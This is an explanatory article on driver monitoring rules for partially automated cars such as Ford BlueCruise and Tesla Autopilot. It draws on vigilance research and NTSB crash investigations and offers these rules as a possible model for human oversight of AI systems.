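# Driver monitoring rules for partially automated cars as a model for human oversight of AI

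## Partial automation and the driver's job as supervisor

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. The driver keeps full responsibility but has much less to do, and many drivers stop watching. US crash investigators have repeatedly found this problem since 2016, when a car with driving automation engaged was first involved in a fatal crash, near Williston, Florida. Their main remedy is the driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is paying attention. European law now requires a version of it in every new car. People who oversee AI systems elsewhere, such as in hospitals or banks, have a similar job, so the driver rules are a candidate model for human oversight of AI.

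### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association whose standards have no legal force of their own. *J3016* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), based on who steers, who controls speed, who watches for and responds to objects and events, and who takes over when something fails.

A partial automation system, Level 2 on the SAE scale, combines two features. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver sets and slows down to keep a gap behind the car ahead. Lane centering steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Either feature alone is Level 1. With both running, the car can follow a highway for a long time without help, but the driver still has to spot hazards such as a mattress in the lane or a stopped truck. SAE's term for this work is "supervise", which covers monitoring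 how the feature performs, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing whatever else the driving requires. In SAE's example, a driver notices in a curve that the cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead, and brakes.

| | Level 2 (partial) | Level 3 (conditional) | Level 4 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Watching the road and responding | Driver | System | System |
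| Taking over after a failure | Driver | Person, when the system asks or a failure is evident | System |
| Status of the person in the driver's seat | Driver | "Fallback-ready user" | Passenger |

For a supervisor, the important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 3 system does all the driving within set conditions and issues what SAE calls a request to intervene when it reaches their limits. For example, if a car driving itself in a traffic jam comes upon a crash where emergency crews are sending everyone to the exit, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who then drives. A Level 2 system may fail without any alert, so the driver has to watch the road to notice the failure. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state unaided, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. According to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, an overview from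 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the cars now on sale to consumers offer only driver assistance and partial automation.

The levels describe the feature that is running, so one car can be at Level 1 on a side street and Level 2 on the highway ten minutes later. They also describe the role the designers have assigned to the person in the driver's seat, regardless of what that person is doing. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the official summary of the same standard, states that a driver who neglects to monitor the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) puts it more bluntly for the public: "You must constantly supervise these support features". A Level 2 label therefore indicates what the designers expect of the driver, but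 it is not evidence that drivers can supervise for an hour at a stretch, or that they do.

### BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise, introduced in 2021 on the electric Mustang Mach-E, shows the division of labor in practice. The NTSB examined version 1.0 after two Mach-Es struck stationary cars in early 2024, killing three people. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), documents how the system worked, including a cruise control limit that Ford had left out of the owner's manual.

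BlueCruise has two modes. The hands-required mode runs at up to 113 mph on most roads with visible lane markings on both sides. The hands-free mode runs at up to 80 mph and only in Blue Zones, Ford's term for highways that have dedicated entrance and exit ramps and for which the car carries detailed maps. If the driver accelerates past 80, the system returns to the hands-required mode. The car enforces the Blue Zone boundary, which NTSB counted in Ford's favor because it does not depend on drivers obeying an instruction. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*, the technology works on 97% of the US and Canadian highways that lack intersections and traffic signals. A construction site does not by itself end hands-free driving, although closed or narrowed lanes usually will.

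The most important limit is that Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). Ford defines a stationary vehicle as one that the car's sensors have never detected in motion, which includes a car that broke down in the lane a minute before the Ford arrived but not one that brakes to a halt within range of the sensors.

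Ford limited the cruise control's response to stationary vehicles at high speed because, at long range, the sensors can mistake a road sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car. Braking hard for a bridge at 70 mph endangers the traffic behind. Below 65 mph, the cruise control may slow for a stationary vehicle if the sensors classify it as a hazard.

Automatic emergency braking, a separate feature, does not fully close the gap. According to the manual, it works from 3 mph up to the car's top speed. But it acts only when radar and camera together give a high level of confidence, and Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. A driver can also switch the feature off and keep using BlueCruise.

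So on an unlit highway at 70 mph, the only reliable safeguard against a stopped car is the driver. Ford's manual tells owners that they are responsible for watching the road at all times and that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph cutoff, which the designers knew about. A fuller manual might not help much. NTSB made a related point about another Ford setting, which lets drivers choose a cruising speed up to 20 mph over the speed limit. It judged that expecting drivers to understand the system's limitations while they weigh the risk of speeding is not an effective safety strategy.

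Newer software has not removed the problem. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports the NTSB's finding that even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the two crashes. Use keeps growing. Drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles, according to Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, and Ford plans a second generation for 2027 that will handle a highway trip from on-ramp to off-ramp. Levin's *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* notes that the driver will still have to watch.

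Systems like BlueCruise are common. Among 2023 models sold in the US by nine large carmakers, 54% had lane centering, and cars with lane centering also have adaptive cruise control. The safety benefit of these systems is uncertain. NTSB cites a 2024 comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, of Nissan and BMW models with partial automation against the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features such as emergency braking. The cars with partial automation did not crash less often, and IIHS concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience. The comparison covered model years 2013 to 2019, so it cannot settle the question for current cars, but it is a reason not to assume that the automation will make up for a driver who has stopped supervising it.

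### How a car monitors its driver

Carmakers use two main methods to monitor the driver. The older one uses a sensor to measure the small turning force, or torque, that a hand applies to the steering wheel. It can show that someone is touching the wheel, but not where they are looking. The newer one uses a camera aimed at the driver's face to estimate gaze direction from the position of the eyes and head. In Ford's Mach-E, the camera is on top of the steering column. Ford's BlueCruise system monitors both torque and gaze in its hands-required mode. In hands-free mode, the driver must apply torque to switch the system on, and after that it monitors only gaze.

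Both methods measure a proxy for attention, because no sensor in a car can measure attention directly. When the proxy indicates that the driver has stopped paying attention, the car typically starts with a warning light or a chime, then escalates.

### Who can require what

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations. Its investigators can take apart a wrecked car's electronics, but the agency does not assign legal blame, and it cannot write rules, fine companies or recall vehicles. Its recommendations on driver monitoring have had limited effect. In 2020 it asked the federal regulator to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE, and then to require systems that met them. SAE did not respond. The regulator did research, but by early 2026 there was still no standard. The NTSB closed its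 old requests and issued a broader one.

That regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation. It writes the binding federal safety standards for new cars, investigates suspected defects, can order recalls, and requires carmakers to report certain crashes that happen with Level 2 systems in use. One of its newer standards addresses the stopped-car problem. From September 2029, nearly all new light vehicles must have emergency braking that avoids hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and that at least activates at speeds up to about 90 mph. NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at roughly 39 mph if its brakes came on about 146 feet away, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at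 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. The calculation only illustrates what is possible, because the standard does not specify how much the brakes must slow a car traveling faster than 62 mph.

The two agencies often investigate the same crashes for different purposes. NTSB could recommend changes to Ford, but only NHTSA could require them. NHTSA opened its own inquiry into BlueCruise in April 2024, after learning of the two fatal collisions, and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, which must come before any decision on a recall.

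The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tests new cars and publishes star ratings. Its criteria are not legally binding. They influence carmakers through buyers and marketing departments, so they can be stricter than the law. A car now needs eye-tracking driver monitoring to earn Euro NCAP's top rating. In the US, IIHS has rated the safeguards on partial automation since 2024, also without legal force.

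A carmaker needs type approval, official certification that a new model meets the legal requirements, before it can sell the model in the European Union. Some of those requirements start out as United Nations regulations, which governments negotiate through the UN Economic Commission for Europe. A UN regulation takes effect in the countries that choose to apply it, and many do, including the EU's members and Japan. The United States has stayed outside that system and writes its own standards.

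The EU's distraction warning rule applies to all driving, not only to partially automated cars. The EU has required the warning in new models since 2024 and, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), requires it in all new cars and vans from 7 July 2026. Even a small hatchback with no lane centering must have it, and it must work while the driver is steering by hand. The rule therefore treats looking away as a hazard of driving in general. It isn't based on a judgment that supervising automation is harder than driving, which matters when using it as a model for AI oversight. Rules written specifically for Level 2 are separate, chiefly in UN Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance systems.

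### From drivers to overseers of AI

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person, the overseer, to watch an AI system and giving them the means to correct or stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. A Level 2 driver is an overseer, as is a bank employee who signs off on an AI system's credit decisions or an engineer who approves an AI agent's actions before it carries them out.

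Any overseer can have a lapse, a period of not attending well enough to catch a failure. Car regulators now plan for lapses by limiting how long a driver may look away, requiring the car to check the driver's attention, and prescribing what happens next. How much of that would work for overseers who have no road to watch, and whose mistakes may not come to light for months?

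## Why people who supervise reliable automation stop watching

Whether driver monitoring would help people who oversee other automated systems depends partly on why their attention lapses. A driver who fails to see a stopped car may be daydreaming, drunk, playing a phone game, or dulled by forty minutes on an empty highway. People can prevent only some of these lapses by trying.

| Kind of lapse | What happens | Can the person prevent it by trying? |
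|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | Detection gets worse the longer a dull watch goes on | Briefly; a break works better |
| Mind-wandering | Thoughts drift elsewhere, even if the eyes stay on the task | Not reliably, because it starts without a decision |
| Complacency | The person checks the automation less because it has usually worked | Partly, but nothing prompts the extra checking |
| Deliberate misuse | The person chooses to do something else, such as watch a film | Yes |
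| Impairment | Alcohol, drugs or lack of sleep reduce the person's capacity | Only beforehand |

Lapses often combine several of these causes. In one of the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found that the driver was impaired, probably using a phone and relying too much on the automation. The driver was also speeding.

The argument for designing cars around lapses in attention is roughly that even competent, motivated people lapse in a predictable pattern, that they lapse more often as the automation improves because they see fewer failures, and that instructions do not eliminate these lapses, so designers have to plan for them. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

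### Attention fades on a quiet watch

Systematic research on the problem began in World War II. British aircrews watched radar screens over the Bay of Biscay for blips that indicated German submarines, and the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, the crews were extensively trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried it out.

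Mackworth devised a deliberately dull task, the clock test. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a 6-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Some people watched for two hours, some for one, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest in between. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who rested after the first half hour recovered completely.

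Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have reproduced it many times. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, plots results from three laboratories. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to a little above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, at least half of the loss occurs within 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35. Jumping spiders show a similar decline, so it is hard to attribute it to a bad attitude.

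Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, they may become more cautious and want stronger evidence before reporting anything, or they may simply stop attending for a few seconds. *The vigilance decrement* recounts that See and colleagues pooled 138 test conditions in 1995 and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that growing caution can look like lost sensitivity when people raise few false alarms to begin with, because the false alarm rate then has no room to fall. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three explanations, but when another team applied their method to a large existing data set, momentary lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. The dispute matters in practice because a driver who has stopped attending needs an interruption,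 while a driver who sees a dark shape ahead and waits to be sure needs better information about it.

Supervising a car is also a more complex task than watching a pointer, and performance sometimes declines less over time on complex tasks. In the 1960s Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed a fair number of signals throughout. But Jerison found that when people monitored three displays, their performance began to fall from the first signal. Practice may explain some of the difference, since in 1981 Fisk and Schneider found no decline once people had repeated a detection task often enough to do it automatically.

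The claim that lapses are regular is well supported for quiet, repetitive watching, which is close to what a driver does in a Level 2 car on an open highway at night. The support is weaker for dense city traffic. The laboratory tests may understate the problem, because their signals came about 30 times an hour, while a driver can go weeks without meeting a failure that matters.

### Rarer failures are easier to miss

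Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why better automation can make the supervisor's job harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the automatic controls and take over when they failed.

Mackworth found that people cannot attend effectively to a quiet display for much longer than half an hour, so an alarm has to do the monitoring. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen the equipment work acceptably for a long time will not be checking it. One classic fix was to make operators keep a log of the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

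Control skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner when taking over. Operators also need time to learn the current situation, and those at manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time. And because something has usually gone wrong by then, taking over calls for more skill than normal operation.

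Designers hand a decision to a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. Bainbridge's most serious point is that a person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. She called this an impossible task. The problem is less severe for drivers, since anyone can see that a car should not hit a parked truck. A bank employee who reviews an AI system's credit decisions often has no such obvious standard.

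She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She supported this with other people's research and industry examples, and ran no experiment of her own. Later experiments tested parts of the argument.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others it alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people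 with the alternating one.

This supports a narrower claim than "better automation makes people careless". The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, which suggests that predictability dulled their checking more than quality did. When monitoring was their only task, participants showed no complacency and caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. In the experiment, people were choosing where to spend attention when several things competed for it, and a driver with a phone within reach faces the same choice.

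In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in their artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when the hazards became rare.

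Mind-wandering may explain much of this. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, a prompt asked whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind-wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. A statistical model that predicted misses from mind-wandering alone did at least as well as models that also included the rarity of the target. Removing mind-wandering from the model made the evidence for the model more than a thousand times weaker. The measure relies on honest self-reports, and people hunting for letters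 on a home computer have less reason to concentrate than drivers do. Still, the result suggests that people may miss rare events because their minds wander during long stretches in which nothing happens.

Better automation does not necessarily make a car more dangerous. The supervisor misses a larger share of failures, but there are fewer failures to miss. In the 2005 experiment, targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose fourfold, so the number of missed targets per bag fell by a factor of about 12.

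Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At exactly those cut-off frequencies, players would miss the more common item about 0.8 times per thousand bags and the rarer one about 1.1 times. This comparison is the least favorable to better machines that the figures allow, and a game is very different from highway driving. But it shows how a supervisor's lapses could cancel most of the gain from a better machine. The IIHS comparison in which cars with partial automation did not crash less often is consistent with that.

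### What Level 2 drivers do on the road

Laboratory participants are in no real danger, and they usually can't use their phones. Naturalistic studies avoid both problems by recording people on their everyday drives.

Studies have found that drivers look away from the road more when the automation is on. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement while using driving automation systems* covers 19 drivers from a Virginia study and compares periods when their driver assistance was active with periods when it was available but off. With the systems active, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road, in longer and more frequent glances, and were more likely to be browsing on a phone. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* draws on 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in uneventful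 highway driving. Their off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on, and fewer of them were related to driving. Researchers quoted by ScienceAlert found that Autopilot drivers did not make up for this by looking ahead for longer between glances.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after they engaged Autopilot, they looked down and at the center of the dashboard more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. A vigilance decrement takes minutes to build up, so it cannot explain an immediate change. These drivers had apparently decided, or already learned, that the car needed less of their attention.

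Drivers seem to pay less attention as they get used to assisted driving. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, summarizes two studies from 2021. Dunn and colleagues found that drivers who were used to assisted driving were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the system active as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues found that the longer drivers had used such a system, the more disengaged they became, and the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. Mütze works for the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for stricter limits on distraction, but the two studies agree with the others and with surveys of owners, including one that IIHS published in 2022.

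These studies had small samples, and the drivers chose when to use the automation. If they turned it on mainly where the road was easy, the easy driving may explain some of the extra looking away. That explanation fits the Tesla owners less well, because their behavior changed as soon as they turned on the automation, when the road was still the same.

A more basic objection is that looking away more often doesn't necessarily mean missing hazards. In 2019, Fridman and others at MIT reported that Autopilot drivers appeared to remain functionally vigilant, meaning that they still paid enough attention to step in when needed. This is the best evidence against the pessimistic view, and it deserves some weight. People can take in a good deal from short glances, and most drivers who look away get home safely.

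The MIT finding is limited to how drivers coped with the situations that came up, in cars of that period, which needed frequent correction. A supervisor who has to step in every few miles is constantly reminded to watch, much like the participants in 1993 whose automation kept changing. Drivers might do well under those conditions and still do badly with a system that makes a serious mistake once a year. The MIT finding and the glance studies can both be right, since a driver who looks away more may still catch the common problems. Neither is much evidence of how drivers would respond to a stationary car on an unlit highway, because few drivers ever meet one.

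### Whether trying harder helps

In one version of Mackworth's clock test, participants also waited for instructions by telephone. After an hour, they received a single message urging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. In another version, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told participants to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but the briefing made no difference.

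Shalev describes the phone message as motivating, but *The vigilance decrement* credits the interruption itself. From the same research, it also credits rest breaks and feedback on performance, and concludes that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The interruption is the better explanation because it also explains why the briefing failed. It also fits a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, in which a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. So a designer can counter fading attention, but not with a warning in the owner's manual.

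People's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, known as the prevalence effect, is even harder to correct. Becker and colleagues list remedies that failed to reduce it. Experimenters made people wait before answering, and split displays in half so that there was less to search at a time. They also used an eye tracker to show people in real time which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. This neither made searches more thorough nor reduced the effect, which is a reason to doubt that gaze tracking alone would solve the problem. Filming participants improved their detection overall, perhaps because being watched makes people try harder, but the gap between rare and common targets remained.

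*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a visual search task, and only one helped people find rare targets. That change was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they had been right. It also led to more false alarms.

Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit without that drawback. They tested 102 students on searches in which one display in ten contained a target. Half of the students also saw 50 extra displays with known targets, scattered through the task, and got feedback after each. These students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Follow-up experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped only when they closely resembled the real ones.

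To keep screeners alert, airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screeners the weapons were fake. Bainbridge warned against making the automation itself fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. But nobody can safely stage a stopped truck on a highway to keep a driver alert.

Deliberate misuse, such as opening a game on a phone, is different because the driver chooses it, so this is where instructions should be most likely to work. Yet the drivers in the Virginia study browsed on their phones more when the automation was on. One likely reason is that each uneventful trip gives the driver some evidence that watching is unnecessary, so complacency makes misuse seem reasonable. Impairment is even harder to address with instructions during the drive, because alcohol also weakens the judgment needed to follow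 them.

### What the designer has to plan for

Even if every step so far holds, it does not follow that the designer must act. One could accept that drivers lapse and still hold them responsible, as the law usually does. The argument also needs the premise that the designer is in a better position than drivers to prevent the harm.

Expecting designers to plan for loss of vigilance and mind-wandering is easy to defend, because drivers cannot reliably prevent either by effort and designers can predict both before selling a car. The case is harder for deliberate misuse, because the driver has a real choice. The usual answer is that designers should also plan for foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse they can expect even though it goes against the instructions. This does not excuse the driver, but the people in a stopped car ahead had no part in the driver's choice, and the designer knew some drivers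 would make it.

Designers can plan for lapses without monitoring the supervisor. Bainbridge mostly suggested changes to the machine and the job. She recommended that a system shut itself down where that is simple and cheap. She also wanted systems to fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the operator can no longer recover. To keep up their skills, operators should spend part of each shift controlling the process by hand, she suggested. Some evidently wanted to, since the night shift at one plant she knew of switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

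Several of these suggestions are hard to apply to a car. It cannot simply shut down at 70 mph, and it cannot make a failure obvious if it has not detected the failure. Hands-on driving is easy to arrange, but it gives up the convenience people paid for. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge went further, advising against building the process at all if reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Carmakers have instead kept the driver as the safeguard and added equipment to check that the driver is watching.

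## Driver error or design: what crash investigators concluded

NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists six completed cases. In each, a car with partial automation running hit something, and the driver did nothing effective to prevent it. The agency named the driver's inattention in every case, but it also asked why the car had allowed it. Over the four Tesla crashes it investigated between 2016 and 2020, the agency gave more and more weight to the role of the carmaker and then to that of the federal regulator.

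The NTSB ends an investigation by naming a probable cause, which can combine several causes, and any contributing factors. The agency's rules, reprinted in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), define its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages. So investigators can name a driver's inattention as a cause and still conclude that someone else is better placed to fix the problem.

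### Williston

On May 7, 2016, a man was driving a Tesla Model S on a Florida highway with Autopilot steering and holding 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. Both drivers could see far enough to prevent the crash, but neither did. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the Tesla's driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognize a truck crossing its path, and the car never slowed.

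Nobody knows what the driver was doing. Investigators ruled out alcohol, drugs and fatigue. They found no evidence that he was using his phone or either of his laptops, but crash damage made the check inconclusive for the phone and one laptop.

Investigators had a much better record of what the car had sensed. Autopilot used steering torque to gauge the driver's engagement. It ran for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. When it detected no hands, it displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel, then sounded a chime, then a louder chime. He got the message seven times and the first chime six times, but never the louder one. He seems to have learned how little he had to hold the wheel to keep Autopilot running.

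The NTSB criticized the torque sensor as a "poor surrogate" for engagement, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It also criticized how long the system waited to warn the driver. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, depending on conditions, and the driver once went nearly six minutes between warnings with no hands detected. At the time, European regulators were preparing to require a first warning after 15 seconds.

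In this crash, the timing probably mattered more than the sensor. The sensor registered, apparently correctly, that the driver's hands were off the wheel for almost the whole trip, but Tesla's software allowed it. A camera connected to the same slow timer would have changed little.

Tesla's manual said that drivers should use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways with entrance and exit ramps. The car's map data distinguished between types of road, but Tesla let drivers decide where to use the system. This driver had used Autopilot for nearly half an hour on a road with no center divider.

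The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". The agency said Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task". The NTSB thus treated the design as an indirect factor, which contributed to the crash through the driver's overreliance and inattention.

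Board member Christopher Hart went further in a concurring statement, which the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined. Hart thought Tesla had introduced the automation because it could, without thinking enough about the person using it. Hart wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that some open it only twice a year, to reset the clock. Fortune (2019) quoted Sumwalt as saying that the system "gave far too much leeway to the driver".

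Tesla had already changed the system in September 2016 with an update to its whole fleet. The update warned drivers sooner in most conditions and, after three warnings, disabled Autosteer for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. NHTSA closed its own investigation into the crash in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

### Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach

In January 2018, a Tesla driver was commuting on a busy freeway in Culver City, California, with Autopilot on and a coffee and a bagel within reach. The vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla's sensors no longer recognized anything in front of it, so it sped up toward the 80 mph he had set and hit the truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. A witness thought the driver had been looking down at a phone or something similar. The driver denied using his phone, and records showed only that he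 had not been calling or texting.

The driver had owned the car for about six months. He had not read the manual, but he knew the car didn't fully drive itself, and he told investigators that this made the name "Autopilot" inaccurate. He also said he had kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the car's torque sensor detected his hands for 78 seconds out of 29 minutes on Autopilot. If he was telling the truth, a torque sensor can miss a hand that is on the wheel, just as it can detect the hand of a driver who is looking elsewhere.

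The sensor detected no hands on the wheel during the last 3 minutes 41 seconds before the crash, and the car gave no warning. Traffic had slowed, and between 8 and 25 mph Tesla's software allowed ten minutes without hands before the first alert. Tesla had cut that to two minutes by the time the NTSB reported. The NTSB's probable cause listed the driver's failure to respond to the fire truck first, but it also included Autopilot's design, which the NTSB had called only a contributing factor in the Williston crash.

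Two months after the Culver City crash, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, steered itself out of its lane into the paved wedge between the freeway and an exit ramp. It accelerated to 71 mph and struck the end of a concrete barrier. The crash killed the driver, Walter Huang, who had probably been playing a game on his phone.

In this crash, the torque sensor readings were more reassuring. CNN's *NTSB* (2018) reported the agency's preliminary data, in which the sensor detected Huang's hands for about 34 of the last 60 seconds, though not in the final six. Earlier in the trip the car had warned him to put his hands on the wheel, but it gave no such warning in the last 15 minutes. He had his hands on the wheel for more than half of the last minute and still missed the car leaving its lane. The NTSB had predicted this failure after Williston, and a shorter timer would not have prevented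 it.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as the car steering into the wedge between diverging lanes because of the system's limitations, followed by the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system. It lists the car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing factor because it facilitated his complacency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*, the board also found that unless Tesla improved its monitoring, misuse of Autopilot was to be expected and the risk of further crashes would remain, so the agency was treating the driver's phone game as foreseeable misuse.

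The March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one in Williston. A truck crossed the highway in front of a Tesla Model 3 doing 69 mph, the car went under the trailer, and its 50-year-old driver died. But according to preliminary findings reported by Consumer Reports, the driver had switched on Autopilot only 10 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last eight.

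A monitoring system that waits even 15 seconds before responding could not have helped him. His case looks more like that of the Tesla owners who began looking away from the road as soon as they engaged Autopilot than that of drivers whose attention drifts after a long, dull stretch.

NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again gives the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and lists Tesla's design as contributing. This time the agency also criticized Tesla for failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for not developing a way to check that carmakers were building in such limits. The NTSB had asked both to act after the Williston crash, in which another car drove under a trailer in much the same way, and it now counted their inaction as part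 of the explanation.

The shift toward blaming design did not continue in the NTSB's findings on the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024. The Fords had the camera that the Teslas lacked, and the NTSB still found their monitoring ineffective, because one driver's brief looks at the road kept resetting the timer and the other could have held a phone in her line of sight undetected. Yet the NTSB did not cite monitoring in either probable cause. In San Antonio, the contributing factors were the system's inability to respond to a stationary vehicle and where that vehicle had stopped. In Philadelphia, they were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its speed-limiting feature. The NTSB did not explain the omission, but one possible reason is that it is harder to conclude that a monitoring system caused a crash when the driver may have been drunk, or when nobody can show that an earlier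 alert would have brought her eyes back in time.

### Tempe, where the overseer was an employee

The people in these cars were private owners who had bought the automation as a convenience. Rafaela Vasquez, by contrast, watched the automation as her job. She was a test operator for Uber, which was developing a car that would eventually need no driver. On the night of March 18, 2018, she was behind the wheel on a test route in Tempe, Arizona, when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was traveling at about 39 mph.

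Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and had been glancing down at it throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded in its 2019 report that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

Uber's system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never identified her as a pedestrian. To avoid needless hard braking, Uber's engineers had programmed the system to delay braking for a second when it suddenly detected an imminent collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep it from interfering with the test software, so the car depended on Vasquez in an emergency.

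Uber had weakened the supervision of its operators while it depended on them. Until late 2017 it put two people in each test car, one in the driver's seat and one beside them to log how the system performed. Then it dropped the second person, which left the remaining operator with some of that person's work and no colleague who would have noticed her watching a television show. Uber banned phone use, and a camera facing the operator would have shown her breaking the rule, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

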